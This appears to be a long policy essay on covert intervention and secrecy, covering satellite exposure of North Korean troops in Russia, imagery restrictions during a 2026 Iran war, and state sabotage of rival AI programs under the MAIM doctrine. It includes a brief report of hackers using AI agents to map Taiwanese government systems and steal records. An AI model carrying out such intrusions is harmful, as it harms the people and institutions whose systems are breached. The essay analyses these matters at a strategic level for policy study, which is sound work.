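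South Korea's intelligence agency published satellite images and pointed to frequent flights by large Russian cargo planes between Vladivostok and Pyongyang. But a radar image of ships cannot show who is aboard. TWZ's *South Korea Intelligence Offers Assessment Of North Korean Troops Fighting For Russia* noted that nobody could confirm from the picture alone that the ships carried North Korean troops, so the public still had to trust the agency for the most important fact.

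Two of the three photographs came from Airbus and the third from a South Korean satellite, a government source told The Korea Times (2024). Commercial images can greatly reduce the risk to a government's sources when it exposes a rival, because it can publish a picture that anybody could have bought and keep its better ones secret. This lowers k in the formula for source protection. A government that stayed silent only to protect its sources now has less reason to, so new technology may weaken this motive more than it weakens the fear of escalation.

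Ukraine and the United States also publicised the deployment. North Korea dismissed the reports as "groundless rumors", according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea acknowledges participation of its military in Russia’s war against Ukraine*. When asked about the satellite images that October, Putin neither confirmed nor denied that they showed North Koreans. Ukraine reported the first clashes in November and later took at least two prisoners.

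Exposure did not stop the deployment. Ukraine eventually estimated that up to 14,000 North Koreans had gone to Russia, including 3,000 replacements for losses, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea confirms the open secret of its troop deployment to Russia* (2025). But in November the Biden administration let Ukraine fire long-range American missiles into Russia, and officials linked the decision to the North Koreans' arrival. Russia responded by firing a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

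This is the clearest escalation in either case, but Washington was reacting to the soldiers, and it would have known about them even if the public had not. Publicity probably made the decision easier to defend. Under Carson's theory, one might have expected more hesitation from a government trying to avoid a direct clash with Russia. American officials may have thought that naming one more of Russia's helpers would not make such a clash more likely.

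On 26 April 2025 Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the general staff, told Putin that Russian forces had retaken the Kursk region and acknowledged that North Korean troops had helped. Two days later Pyongyang confirmed that its troops had fought there on Kim Jong Un's orders, according to RNZ's *North Korea confirms troop deployment to Russia, hails 'heroes'* (2025). Ukraine denied that the fighting in Kursk was over. The two governments dropped the secrecy when they could claim a victory, as Germany had done with the Condor Legion.

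Russia and North Korea's acknowledgement of the North Korean deployment did not make Western governments widen the war. Those governments had treated the deployment as a fact for six months, so they learned little from the admission. It mattered more to the two allies, which could now honour the dead and arrange more help in public. Polskie Radio reported that North Korea cited its defence treaty with Russia and promised to help again if asked. DW described a gala in Pyongyang that displayed a document in which Kim had purportedly approved the attack plans. In June Russia announced that another 6,000 North Korean deminers and military builders would come to Kursk.

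### Buying, delaying and withholding images

In October 2001, when only one commercial satellite could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution, the Pentagon bought all of its available imaging time there. American operators need a licence that lets the government order them to withhold pictures for national security, a power called shutter control. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the government has never formally used this power, and that rules from 2020 limit any restriction to the smallest area and shortest period necessary.

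Informal requests can be enough to get satellite companies to restrict images, because the US government is their largest customer, as the analyst Ollie Ballinger points out in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). In 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had bought for the country. In April 2025 the EU delayed the release of Copernicus images of the Red Sea by 24 to 48 hours, possibly to make it harder for Yemen's Houthi movement to target ships, according to Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea*.

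The Iran war brought much wider limits on satellite images. On 6 March 2026 Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf and nearby war zones by four days. Five days later it lengthened the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it began withholding images of the region indefinitely, after the US government asked all satellite imagery providers to do so, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Vantor also restricted access, but it said in an AFP report carried by Space War that no government had required this.

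In July the EU agreed to an American request to delay Copernicus images of the Gulf by 24 hours, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). The EU declared the decision void two weeks later. Bellingcat then found that Copernicus had been publishing images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank more than a day late since March. AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reports that the European Commission admitted it was restricting images but would not confirm where. By November the satellite company Planet had restored some access.

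Officials feared that Iran would use the pictures to attack American troops. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve that problem, and guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing discoveries. Early images had shown more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where the danger to American troops is less obvious. Embarrassment is therefore a plausible motive, but government agencies declined to explain the requests.

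The restrictions did not hide the damage for long. Iran published its own satellite images, which the Washington Post checked against older Planet pictures and Copernicus data. The Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors soon offered pictures of places that American companies had stopped showing. If Washington and Tehran had both wanted to keep the damage secret, they would have needed Chinese companies to cooperate.

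A short delay can still matter a good deal. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks are most valuable in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. The risk of escalation may also be highest then. In 1970, the ceasefire took effect within eight days of the air battle over Egypt, so a fourteen-day delay could have covered the whole period when secrecy was most useful.

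### Fakes, cover stories and cyber operations

Armies have long tried to fool observers. Russia and Ukraine have both deployed inflatable and wooden decoys, and Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on runways. People can also use AI to alter genuine satellite images or invent new ones. After Flight 17 was shot down, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that appeared to implicate Ukrainian missile launchers. Bellingcat compared them with commercial images and concluded that the ministry had given false dates. Investigators need independent images to refute a fake this way, so restricting access to genuine images makes false ones more effective. A fake may help a government even if it only creates doubt, as the denials did in Bloch and McManus's experiments.

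A government can also offer an innocent explanation for something that everybody can see. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2025) uses a formal model to show how a largely ineffective public measure can disguise an effective covert one. If the target then gives way, the public measure seems to be the reason. The paper illustrates this with the CIA's 1954 operation in Guatemala. Better cameras would not have exposed the deception, because it concerned the cause of an event rather than the event itself.

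Cyber operations leave even less for outsiders to photograph. *Covert Action Reconsidered*, an article on the CIA's website, argues that covert action once had to be small to remain deniable, but that cyberspace allows similar activities on a much larger scale. Some cyber operations are still exposed. *Covert Action, Espionage, and the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* (Poznansky 2021) begins with two examples, China's attack on Microsoft Exchange and Russia's on the software company SolarWinds. FireEye, a private security firm, uncovered the SolarWinds attack after the hackers broke into its own systems.

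Whether outsiders can expose a covert intervention depends heavily on who holds the evidence. Anyone with a few hundred dollars can buy a satellite picture of an airfield, but the traces of a hack are usually on the victim's computers, so the victim, or a security company working for it, can often decide whether anyone else sees them.

### Which secrets are still easy to keep

Large forces that stay in one place for weeks have become very hard to hide. Commercial satellites photograph their bases, and soldiers and their families post online. The same applies to heavy weapons that only a few states own and to large buildings, including data centres. Deaths are also hard to conceal because relatives are involved, as the Conflict Intelligence Team showed after Khasham.

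Small teams, money, intelligence, training, and common weapons that could have come from several countries are much easier to hide than large deployments. So are cyber operations whose victims choose to say nothing. Rivals can probably still collude over these in the old way, by hiding the facts from the public as well as refusing to acknowledge them. With large deployments, they can usually only refuse to acknowledge the facts, as Russia did for years in eastern Ukraine.

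## Attacks on AI programs: what has been proposed and what has happened

An attack on an AI program is a cyber, insider or physical action by a state to slow or disable a rival's AI development. Strategists have discussed such attacks openly since 2025. In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centres from the air during open wars. As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state covertly sabotaged an AI developer.

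### Why a state might attack

The best-known argument that states will attack one another's AI programs appeared in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a rival might build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, and use it to dominate other countries. For instance, the rival could use it to locate the submarines and mobile launchers that a state needs to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The rival might also lose control of its AI, which would then endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is highly likely if a state lets AI systems take over AI research at full speed.

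A state that fears either outcome may want to act before the rival finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Leaders who fear a rival's breakthrough may consider a preventive attack and still decide against it.

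The decision to attack depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a state thinks a rival's project has a 10% chance of giving the rival lasting dominance, which would do the state 100 units of harm. An attack that halved this chance would reduce the expected harm by 5 units. If the attack also carried a 4% risk of a large war that would do 100 units of harm, it would add 4 units of expected harm, so the state would attack. If the chance of dominance were only 6%, the attack would reduce the expected harm by 3 units, and the state would hold back.

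The lower figure may be closer. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks. It argues that a state with AGI would not automatically dominate others, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. It also warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct moment that outsiders can observe. In that case, a state that planned to attack at the last moment might not know when that moment had come.

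### MAIM and its ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is complete, and this expectation should discourage it from trying. They think MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, because sabotage is much easier than defence. Putting a large data centre deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

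They arrange the possible attacks in a ladder:

1. **Espionage:** a state secretly learns about the rival's projects, staff and facilities.
2. **Covert sabotage:** insiders or hackers quietly make the AI's training go worse. The example ladder also puts the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, at this level.
3. **Overt cyberattacks:** the state visibly disrupts data centres or their power supply.
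4. **Physical attacks:** the state strikes data centres or power plants. Hendrycks and colleagues think this will probably be unnecessary.
5. **Broader hostilities:** the state attacks many data centres or threatens things unrelated to AI.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks while its rival is still building. The attacker must therefore judge from intelligence whether a project is dangerous, and it may be wrong. A project is also at risk if any one rival thinks it unacceptable. If each of three rivals had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, there would be about a 27% chance that at least one did so.

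To reduce such mistakes, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want states to build large AI data centres far from cities, so that a strike would not kill many civilians.

### Hidden attacks and public threats

Some of the cyberattacks Hendrycks and colleagues describe would "leave few overt signs of intrusion" and cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". The results of training are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so a developer might mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure. But they also write that "each side's readiness to maim must be common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly.

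These two claims are partly compatible. Everybody can know that a state is able and willing to sabotage AI projects without knowing about any particular attack. But undetected sabotage does little to deter future projects, though it can delay the current one. A developer that blames a failed training run on a bug will probably just try again, and other states will learn nothing from its failure.

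If the developer finds signs of an attack, it may not be able to tell who was responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn, in their discussion of cyberattacks on infrastructure, that this difficulty raises the risk of escalation between great powers. An attacker could avoid the confusion by privately telling the victim, but that wouldn't settle whether both would then keep the secret.

### How far the idea has spread

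CNAS recommends that American policymakers rehearse a scenario in which China is developing AGI, to work out when and how the United States might intervene to prevent it. This proposal is only to plan for intervention. CNAS also wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. On the ladder, this would be espionage or weight theft, aimed at catching up with China rather than stopping it.

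CNAS combines these plans with diplomacy. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which CNAS wants to include AGI. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that Chinese developers, unlike those in Silicon Valley, don't treat it as their guiding goal. If an exercise assumed China was racing for AGI, American officials could therefore learn to see a bid for dominance where there was none.

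The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a government "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the idea, arguing that satellites would easily spot such a facility and that China "would not sit idle". The claim about China is an American prediction, and they cite no Chinese official who has threatened to attack an AI project.

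### The data centre strikes of 2026

In March, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the strikes also cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had recovered using backups or other copies. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres would be targets if the fighting resumed.

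Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centres in mid-September and was open about it. On 26 September its Defence Ministry said the centres "process and transmit intelligence data" for Ukraine's armed forces, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The next day, the ministry posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox". The attacks disrupted internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access*. On 11 October the ministry announced further strikes on data centres, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026).

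Ukraine hit five Russian data centres between 8 and 18 October. It said it was responding to Russian attacks on its own sites, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The Ukrainian company Fire Point announced on Telegram that its drones had struck the second site, in Kaluga, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026).

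The Russian owners confirmed some of the attacks but said little about the damage. The internet company Yandex announced that one centre had "shut down completely" (Antoniuk, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026). The bank Sberbank confirmed the attack on its centre in Balakovo, and open-source investigators had also identified the building, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the dates of all five strikes.

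| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Reported effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Iran | Three Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain | Permanent loss of some data at two sites | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 25 September | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damage, but services continued from backup sites | Meduza |
| 26 September | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown that interrupted several television channels | Meduza |
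| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and shutdown | Antoniuk |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled, according to Fire Point | Xinhua |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown | Antoniuk |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Apparent damage to a centre under construction | The Insider |
| 18 October | Ukraine | VKontakte, St Petersburg | Extent of damage not disclosed | Fortune |

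The Yandex and Sberbank centres that Ukraine hit accounted for about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By mid-November the companies had restored most services, but the newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex said it had permanently lost 3% of the affected cloud customers' data. It had practised for the loss of one of its six data centres, but Ukraine struck three in four days.

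### AI or ordinary computing

The Iranian and Russian strikes seem to have been aimed at general computing. Amazon's sites hosted cloud services for many customers, and Russia cited military intelligence as the reason for its attacks. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus planned in the Emirates, and that project is reportedly under review. Of this year's threats, this one may have come closest to slowing AI construction, but Iran was threatening a wartime enemy's partners, not trying to stop a bid for superintelligence.

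Ukraine's aims are less clear. The three Yandex sites housed all the company's working supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models. Sberbank's Balakovo centre was due to host Russia's largest supercomputer in 2027. Sberbank probably avoided disruption because the unfinished building was not yet running any services, though some commentators thought the bank protects its centres better than Yandex does. The Balakovo strike is also the most likely to have been aimed at future AI development, since destroying the centre would do little immediate harm to the Russian economy.

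But Ukraine had also been attacking refineries and online retailers' warehouses, and its strikes on Yandex disrupted payments, taxis and deliveries. Ukraine described the strikes as retaliation. At least two of the Yandex sites provided ordinary cloud services as well as AI training, so Ukraine could have chosen them to put pressure on Russian civilians and businesses, with the harm to AI as a secondary benefit.

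Russia was also not close to the AI dominance that MAIM is meant to prevent. Sberbank put Russian models up to nine months behind the world's best, while a Kremlin-aligned university estimated a lag of three to five years. The strikes may still have set Russian AI back, because sanctions make Yandex's American chips hard to replace. By mid-October, neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers.

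### What the wartime strikes can show

The strikes support the claim that data centres are hard to defend. Data centres are large, cannot move, and can suffer lasting damage from a drone carrying a fairly light load of explosives. Backups protect services much better than they protect buildings, as Datagroup and most of Amazon's customers found. But a company training a new AI model may have no spare supercomputer to move the work to.

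Shared vulnerability did not deter the attacks. Russia struck Ukrainian data centres even though its own were exposed, and announced more strikes after Ukraine had begun to retaliate. This is a weak test of MAIM, because the two countries had been at war for years and neither was threatening to punish a bid for AI dominance. If the United States or China struck the other's data centres in peacetime, it could start a war.

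The belligerents also followed none of the precautions that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. The Kyiv data centres were in office buildings. The drone attack on Balakovo killed one person and damaged several homes. The data centre there is close to a nuclear power plant, although nobody reported damage to the plant.

These cases reveal very little about secrecy. The attackers were already fighting openly, and Russia and Ukraine wanted credit for their strikes.

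### The record on covert sabotage

Recent reports about foreign states and AI developers mostly concern spying. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to keep out foreign spies. In October the conservative site Hot Air reported that OpenAI had found a spy at its office (Sexton, *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*), but the article is partisan commentary and does not allege sabotage. If these reports are accurate, they put foreign states on the lowest rung of the MAIM ladder. But a spy may be gathering information for later sabotage, and a developer that catches one may not be able to tell.

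The developers may also be poorly placed to notice an attack. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic below the third level of a five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND. The scale measures protection against the theft of model weights, so it is only a rough guide to protection against sabotage, though weak defences against theft would probably help saboteurs too.

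The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that no attack has happened. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that a state had secretly sabotaged an AI developer during the year, and a 10% chance that the public would hear of such an attack if it had happened. If the public heard of none, their 20% estimate should fall only to about 18%.

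## Would rivals stay silent about attacks on AI programs?

In the Cold War cases, the rivals intervened in third countries. Soviet pilots defended North Korea, and American bombers supported the government of Laos. An attack on an AI program would hit the rival itself, often on its own soil, so secrecy would depend on the victim's silence. A government can treat an enemy's help to a third party as a side issue, but its citizens expect it to protect them and their companies.

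No confirmed case shows what a victim would do. The best-known papers on MAIM discuss whether states would attack a rival's AI project and whether the threat of attack would restrain anyone. They do not apply Carson's theory to whether the victim would stay silent, so any answer is an inference from older conflicts. The nearest precedents are Israel's bombing of a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 and Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. In both, a state secretly attacked a technology its rival was developing.

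### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria had nearly finished building with secret North Korean help. Israel did not claim responsibility at the time. According to Calcalist's *Israel Confirms 2007 Attack on Syrian Nuclear Reactor*, Israel expected President Bashar al-Assad to prefer a cover-up, because Syria had not declared the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency and losing it was humiliating. Israeli leaders later said they had wanted to let Assad deny having a nuclear programme and refrain from striking back (Chachko 2018, *The Al-Kibar Strike*).

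Assad used only part of this way out. According to *What Happened to Israel’s Policy of Ambiguity vis-à-vis Syria?*, an analysis from the Israeli research institute INSS, Syria publicly blamed Israel and reserved the right to respond, but claimed that the aircraft had hit an unused military building. The raid was therefore public, but both governments concealed the nature of the target, so Israel was helping to keep Syria's secret.

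Others soon revealed the strike. Fuel tanks with Hebrew writing turned up in Turkey, and Israel had to apologise to the Turks. American officials leaked details to the press, and in 2008 they said publicly that Israel had bombed a secret reactor, as DW reports. Syria still did not retaliate. INSS thinks Israel's ambiguity helped Assad hold back, but for later Israeli raids on weapons convoys in Syria, it gives more weight to his fear of fighting Israel during a civil war.

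Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 makes it harder to know how much the silence mattered. Israel acknowledged that attack at once and defended it in a letter to the UN Security Council, which unanimously condemned the bombing. Israel lost some diplomatic support by being open, but Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back.

A country whose AI program was attacked would also have one less reason than Assad to stay silent. Syria had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so admitting what it had lost would have meant admitting a violation. No comparable treaty forbids a country to train a powerful AI model, so an American or Chinese victim could disclose its losses without confessing to anything, and might win sympathy. The Syrian precedent would fit better if the victim had hidden the project, or if the project broke some future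 agreement on AI.

### Stuxnet

In about 2008, engineers at Natanz, Iran's enrichment plant, noticed that too many centrifuges were failing. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) cites estimates that up to 10% would normally fail and that more than 20% may have been failing. The monitoring instruments showed nothing wrong. Iranian officials blamed one another, shut down large blocks of machines and fired scientists. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges by early 2010, but also notes that this model often broke anyway.

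The attackers had programmed the virus to delete itself in 2012, but a coding error let it spread to computers outside Iran, and security experts in Belarus found it in 2010. Until then Iran did not know about the attack, so its silence was not collusion. In November 2010 its president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Like Assad, he admitted that something had happened but played it down.

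The United States and Israel never officially admitted that they were behind the Stuxnet virus. Sanger reported in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that President Obama decided to accelerate the attacks even after the virus had become public. Iran did not start an open war over them. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that exposing sabotage is very dangerous, though Iran was much weaker than the United States and less able to escalate than China would be.

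### What each side would fear

Carson's argument assumes that war would be so costly that neither rival wants it. This seems true of the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. In a study of Stuxnet, Lindsay argued that cyberattacks are most attractive "when deterrence is intact", presumably because a state that fears open war looks for something milder.

Schuessler thought both sides would hold back only if the stakes were moderate, and it is less clear that they would be here. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that rivals could treat a bid for sole control of superintelligence as an act of war. A government that feared such domination might see losing the AI race as no better than a large war, and it would then have little reason to protect its rival from embarrassment.

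In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not make it safe to invade or coerce a nuclear power. Nobody could rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, a state could lose the AI race and survive, which is a reason for calm. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong.

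Pressure from hawks would probably be stronger after an attack at home than after one on a distant ally. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* says that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review warned that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A president who officially confirmed such an attack would have to carry out the threat or visibly back down, but could avoid both by pretending not to know who was responsible.

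Yet the American government regularly exposes Chinese hacking. On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains that a Chinese contractor had used to scan networks and hide the source of its attacks. According to *Dark models* (Lee 2026), the contractor's targets included NASA and the Senate, and its parent company's clients included China's security ministry and army. The announcement produced no serious demand for war. Officials evidently see little danger in exposing espionage. If they kept quiet about sabotage, the most likely reason would be that sabotage does damage, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

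Carson also expects a rival to read an open attack as a sign of unlimited aims and a hidden one as a sign of restraint. This requires some shared idea of where the limits are. In Korea, both sides could see that Soviet pilots stayed away from UN-held territory. By contrast, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, finds it unclear how provocative an attack on AI infrastructure would be, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in wartime. The victim of a secret attack might see it as restraint or as preparation for something worse. Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder of attacks is partly an attempt to settle such questions in advance.

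### Who would find out, and who would talk

A victim can collude only if it knows it has been attacked and has a good idea who did it. American linguists could hear Soviet pilots speaking Russian, but a corrupted training run might not leave such clear evidence of who was responsible. Generous and colleagues warn that AI could make confident attribution impossible by enabling attacks that are hard to trace and producing disinformation about who carried them out.

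In July 2026 hackers used up to eight AI agents to map 21 government systems in Taiwan, break into at least 85 accounts and steal more than 2,500 personnel records in four days. Dream, an Israeli security firm, described the operation in August but could not tell which AI model the hackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents without naming a culprit, according to Lee. The ministry may have lacked proof. It was probably not trying to spare China embarrassment, because Taiwan's security bureau publishes counts of Chinese attacks.

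Physical attacks would be much easier to trace. Mueller argues that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because American sensors would detect the attack and few countries have the means to carry it out.

Carson's theory also assumes that everyone else who knows will keep quiet, which may be its weakest premise when applied to AI. In Korea, governments held the proof, but private companies build the leading American AI models, so engineers, managers and outside security consultants would probably be the first to learn of an attack. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one of them will reveal it is about 20% if 22 people know, 40% if 50 know, and 63% if 100 know.

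A company would have its own reasons to stay silent, since customers and investors might leave a developer that could not protect its models. But a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can permit a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. An American government that wanted silence could therefore delay disclosure for some time, but it would have to share the secret with more officials and company lawyers.

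China would probably find it easier than the United States to keep an attack secret. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that leading Chinese AI firms have close ties to the government, which can require their help at any time. If so, Washington could be more confident than Beijing that the other side would stay silent. Each government would gain less from its own silence if it expected the other's engineers to reveal the attack.

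### What satellites can see

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to track construction of the largest ones. Outsiders could therefore compare images from before and after a missile strike and see burnt roofs, ruined cooling equipment or a wrecked substation.

Satellite images reveal less about a cyberattack. Infrared images might show that a data centre had gone cold, but the cause could be sabotage, a power cut or routine maintenance. If hackers only disrupted a model's training, the chips would keep running and the building would look normal. Satellites also cannot show how much progress a developer has lost, because that depends on what data it had backed up elsewhere.

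Satellites make it nearly useless to stay silent about a physical attack, but they barely affect silence about hidden sabotage. Attacks with visible effects but uncertain causes, such as a fire in a cooling plant, fall in between. A victim that wanted to avoid a crisis could call the fire an accident, and even an outsider with a good photograph might not be able to prove otherwise.

### When a victim would keep quiet

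The worked example needs one more term to cover a victim. Let r be the cost of leaving an attack unanswered, such as a reputation for weakness or a greater risk of further attacks. The victim stays silent if

(1 − q) × Δp × L > g + r

As before, L is the harm from a large war, Δp is how much exposure would raise the chance of one, q is the chance that others will reveal the secret, and g is what the victim would gain by speaking. If q is 0.2, Δp is 0.04, L is 100 and g is 2, silence reduces the victim's expected harm by 3.2 units. Subtracting g leaves 1.2, so the victim keeps quiet only if r is below 1.2.

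This leaves little room for pride or fear of a repeat attack. If silence would make another attack 10 percentage points more likely, and that attack would do the victim 15 units of harm, then r is 1.5 and the victim speaks out. Secret retaliation could lower r by showing the attacker that the attack had not gone unpunished. The risk of further attacks also doesn't count toward r if exposure would do nothing to reduce it. That may have been Iran's position after the discovery of Stuxnet.

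The table compares three kinds of attack, with illustrative numbers and g fixed at 2.

| | Spying on a developer | Hidden sabotage of a training run | Missile strike on a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that others reveal it (q) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Added risk of a large war from exposure (Δp) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Harm that silence avoids | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Victim stays silent if | Never | r is below 1.2 | Never |

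A victim exposes spying because doing so is fairly safe, and a missile strike because everybody will soon know about it. It has the most reason to keep quiet about sabotage that is serious enough to make exposure dangerous but hidden well enough that few people know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that this same kind of attack would cause little diplomatic trouble.

The result for a missile strike assumes that a press report is as dangerous as an official statement. If an unconfirmed report were only half as dangerous, silence would avoid 10.5 units of harm, and the victim would keep quiet as long as r was below 8.5. But people would have to doubt the report. They might doubt a claim about who started a fire, but they would hardly doubt that a missile had come from China if American sensors had tracked it and the government said nothing. r would also probably be high, because few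 leaders could leave an attack on their own territory unanswered. The victim would more likely name the attacker and hide the extent of the damage.

Even hidden sabotage might not stay secret if the victim wanted to rally support. An American president could use proof of Chinese sabotage to win funding for AI, persuade allies to restrict chip exports or make companies accept stricter security. If this raised g from 2 to 3.5, the president would gain more by speaking than the 3.2 units that silence would save, even if r were zero. Governments do think this way. In April 1970, for example, Israel was asking Washington for jets when it disclosed that Soviet pilots were flying over Egypt.

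### Whether a secret attack could deter anyone

Hendrycks and colleagues want sabotage to discourage states from bidding for AI dominance. Sabotage can do this without publicity, because the threat only has to be known to the people who can stop the project. An attacker could warn the rival government through diplomats, or deliberately leave traces that its intelligence service would recognise. Carson's theory already depends on backstage signals of this kind.

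Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that sabotage can deter a developer that doesn't know who attacked it. Because MAIM relies on stopping a project rather than on retaliation, a developer that expects sabotage may give up regardless of who the saboteur might be. They add that early, limited sabotage can itself serve as a warning to a rival that it has gone too far.

The White House would find it hard to act on a private warning and keep it secret. American companies decide what to train, and Mueller notes that the government has only limited influence over them. Officials would have to tell executives why they should stop, the executives might have to tell their boards, and each disclosure would raise the chance of a leak. Beijing could probably act on a warning with less explanation, because it controls its AI companies more closely.

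Other countries also learn nothing from a secret attack. Israel's experience suggests that an open secret can partly solve this problem. According to PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, Israel believed that the unacknowledged raid had strengthened its deterrence in the region. When Israel admitted the raid in March 2018, its intelligence minister called it a warning to Iran, according to AFP's *Israel admits 2007 Syrian 'nuclear reactor' strike for first time* (2018). Iran's leaders had surely known for years who bombed the reactor, but Israel evidently thought that an official admission would still impress them.

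A deeper problem is that warning a rival makes it harder to fool. In a formal model by Vićić and colleagues, a state secretly sabotages its rival's work so that the rival loses faith in its own ability. Combined with open pressure such as sanctions, this can persuade the rival to give up. But the effect shrinks as the rival grows more confident that the attacker can and will sabotage it, because it starts to blame its failures on sabotage rather than its engineers. In the extreme case, the attacker gains nothing from sabotage but has to continue, because the rival will assume sabotage anyway and would be even more encouraged if its results suddenly improved.

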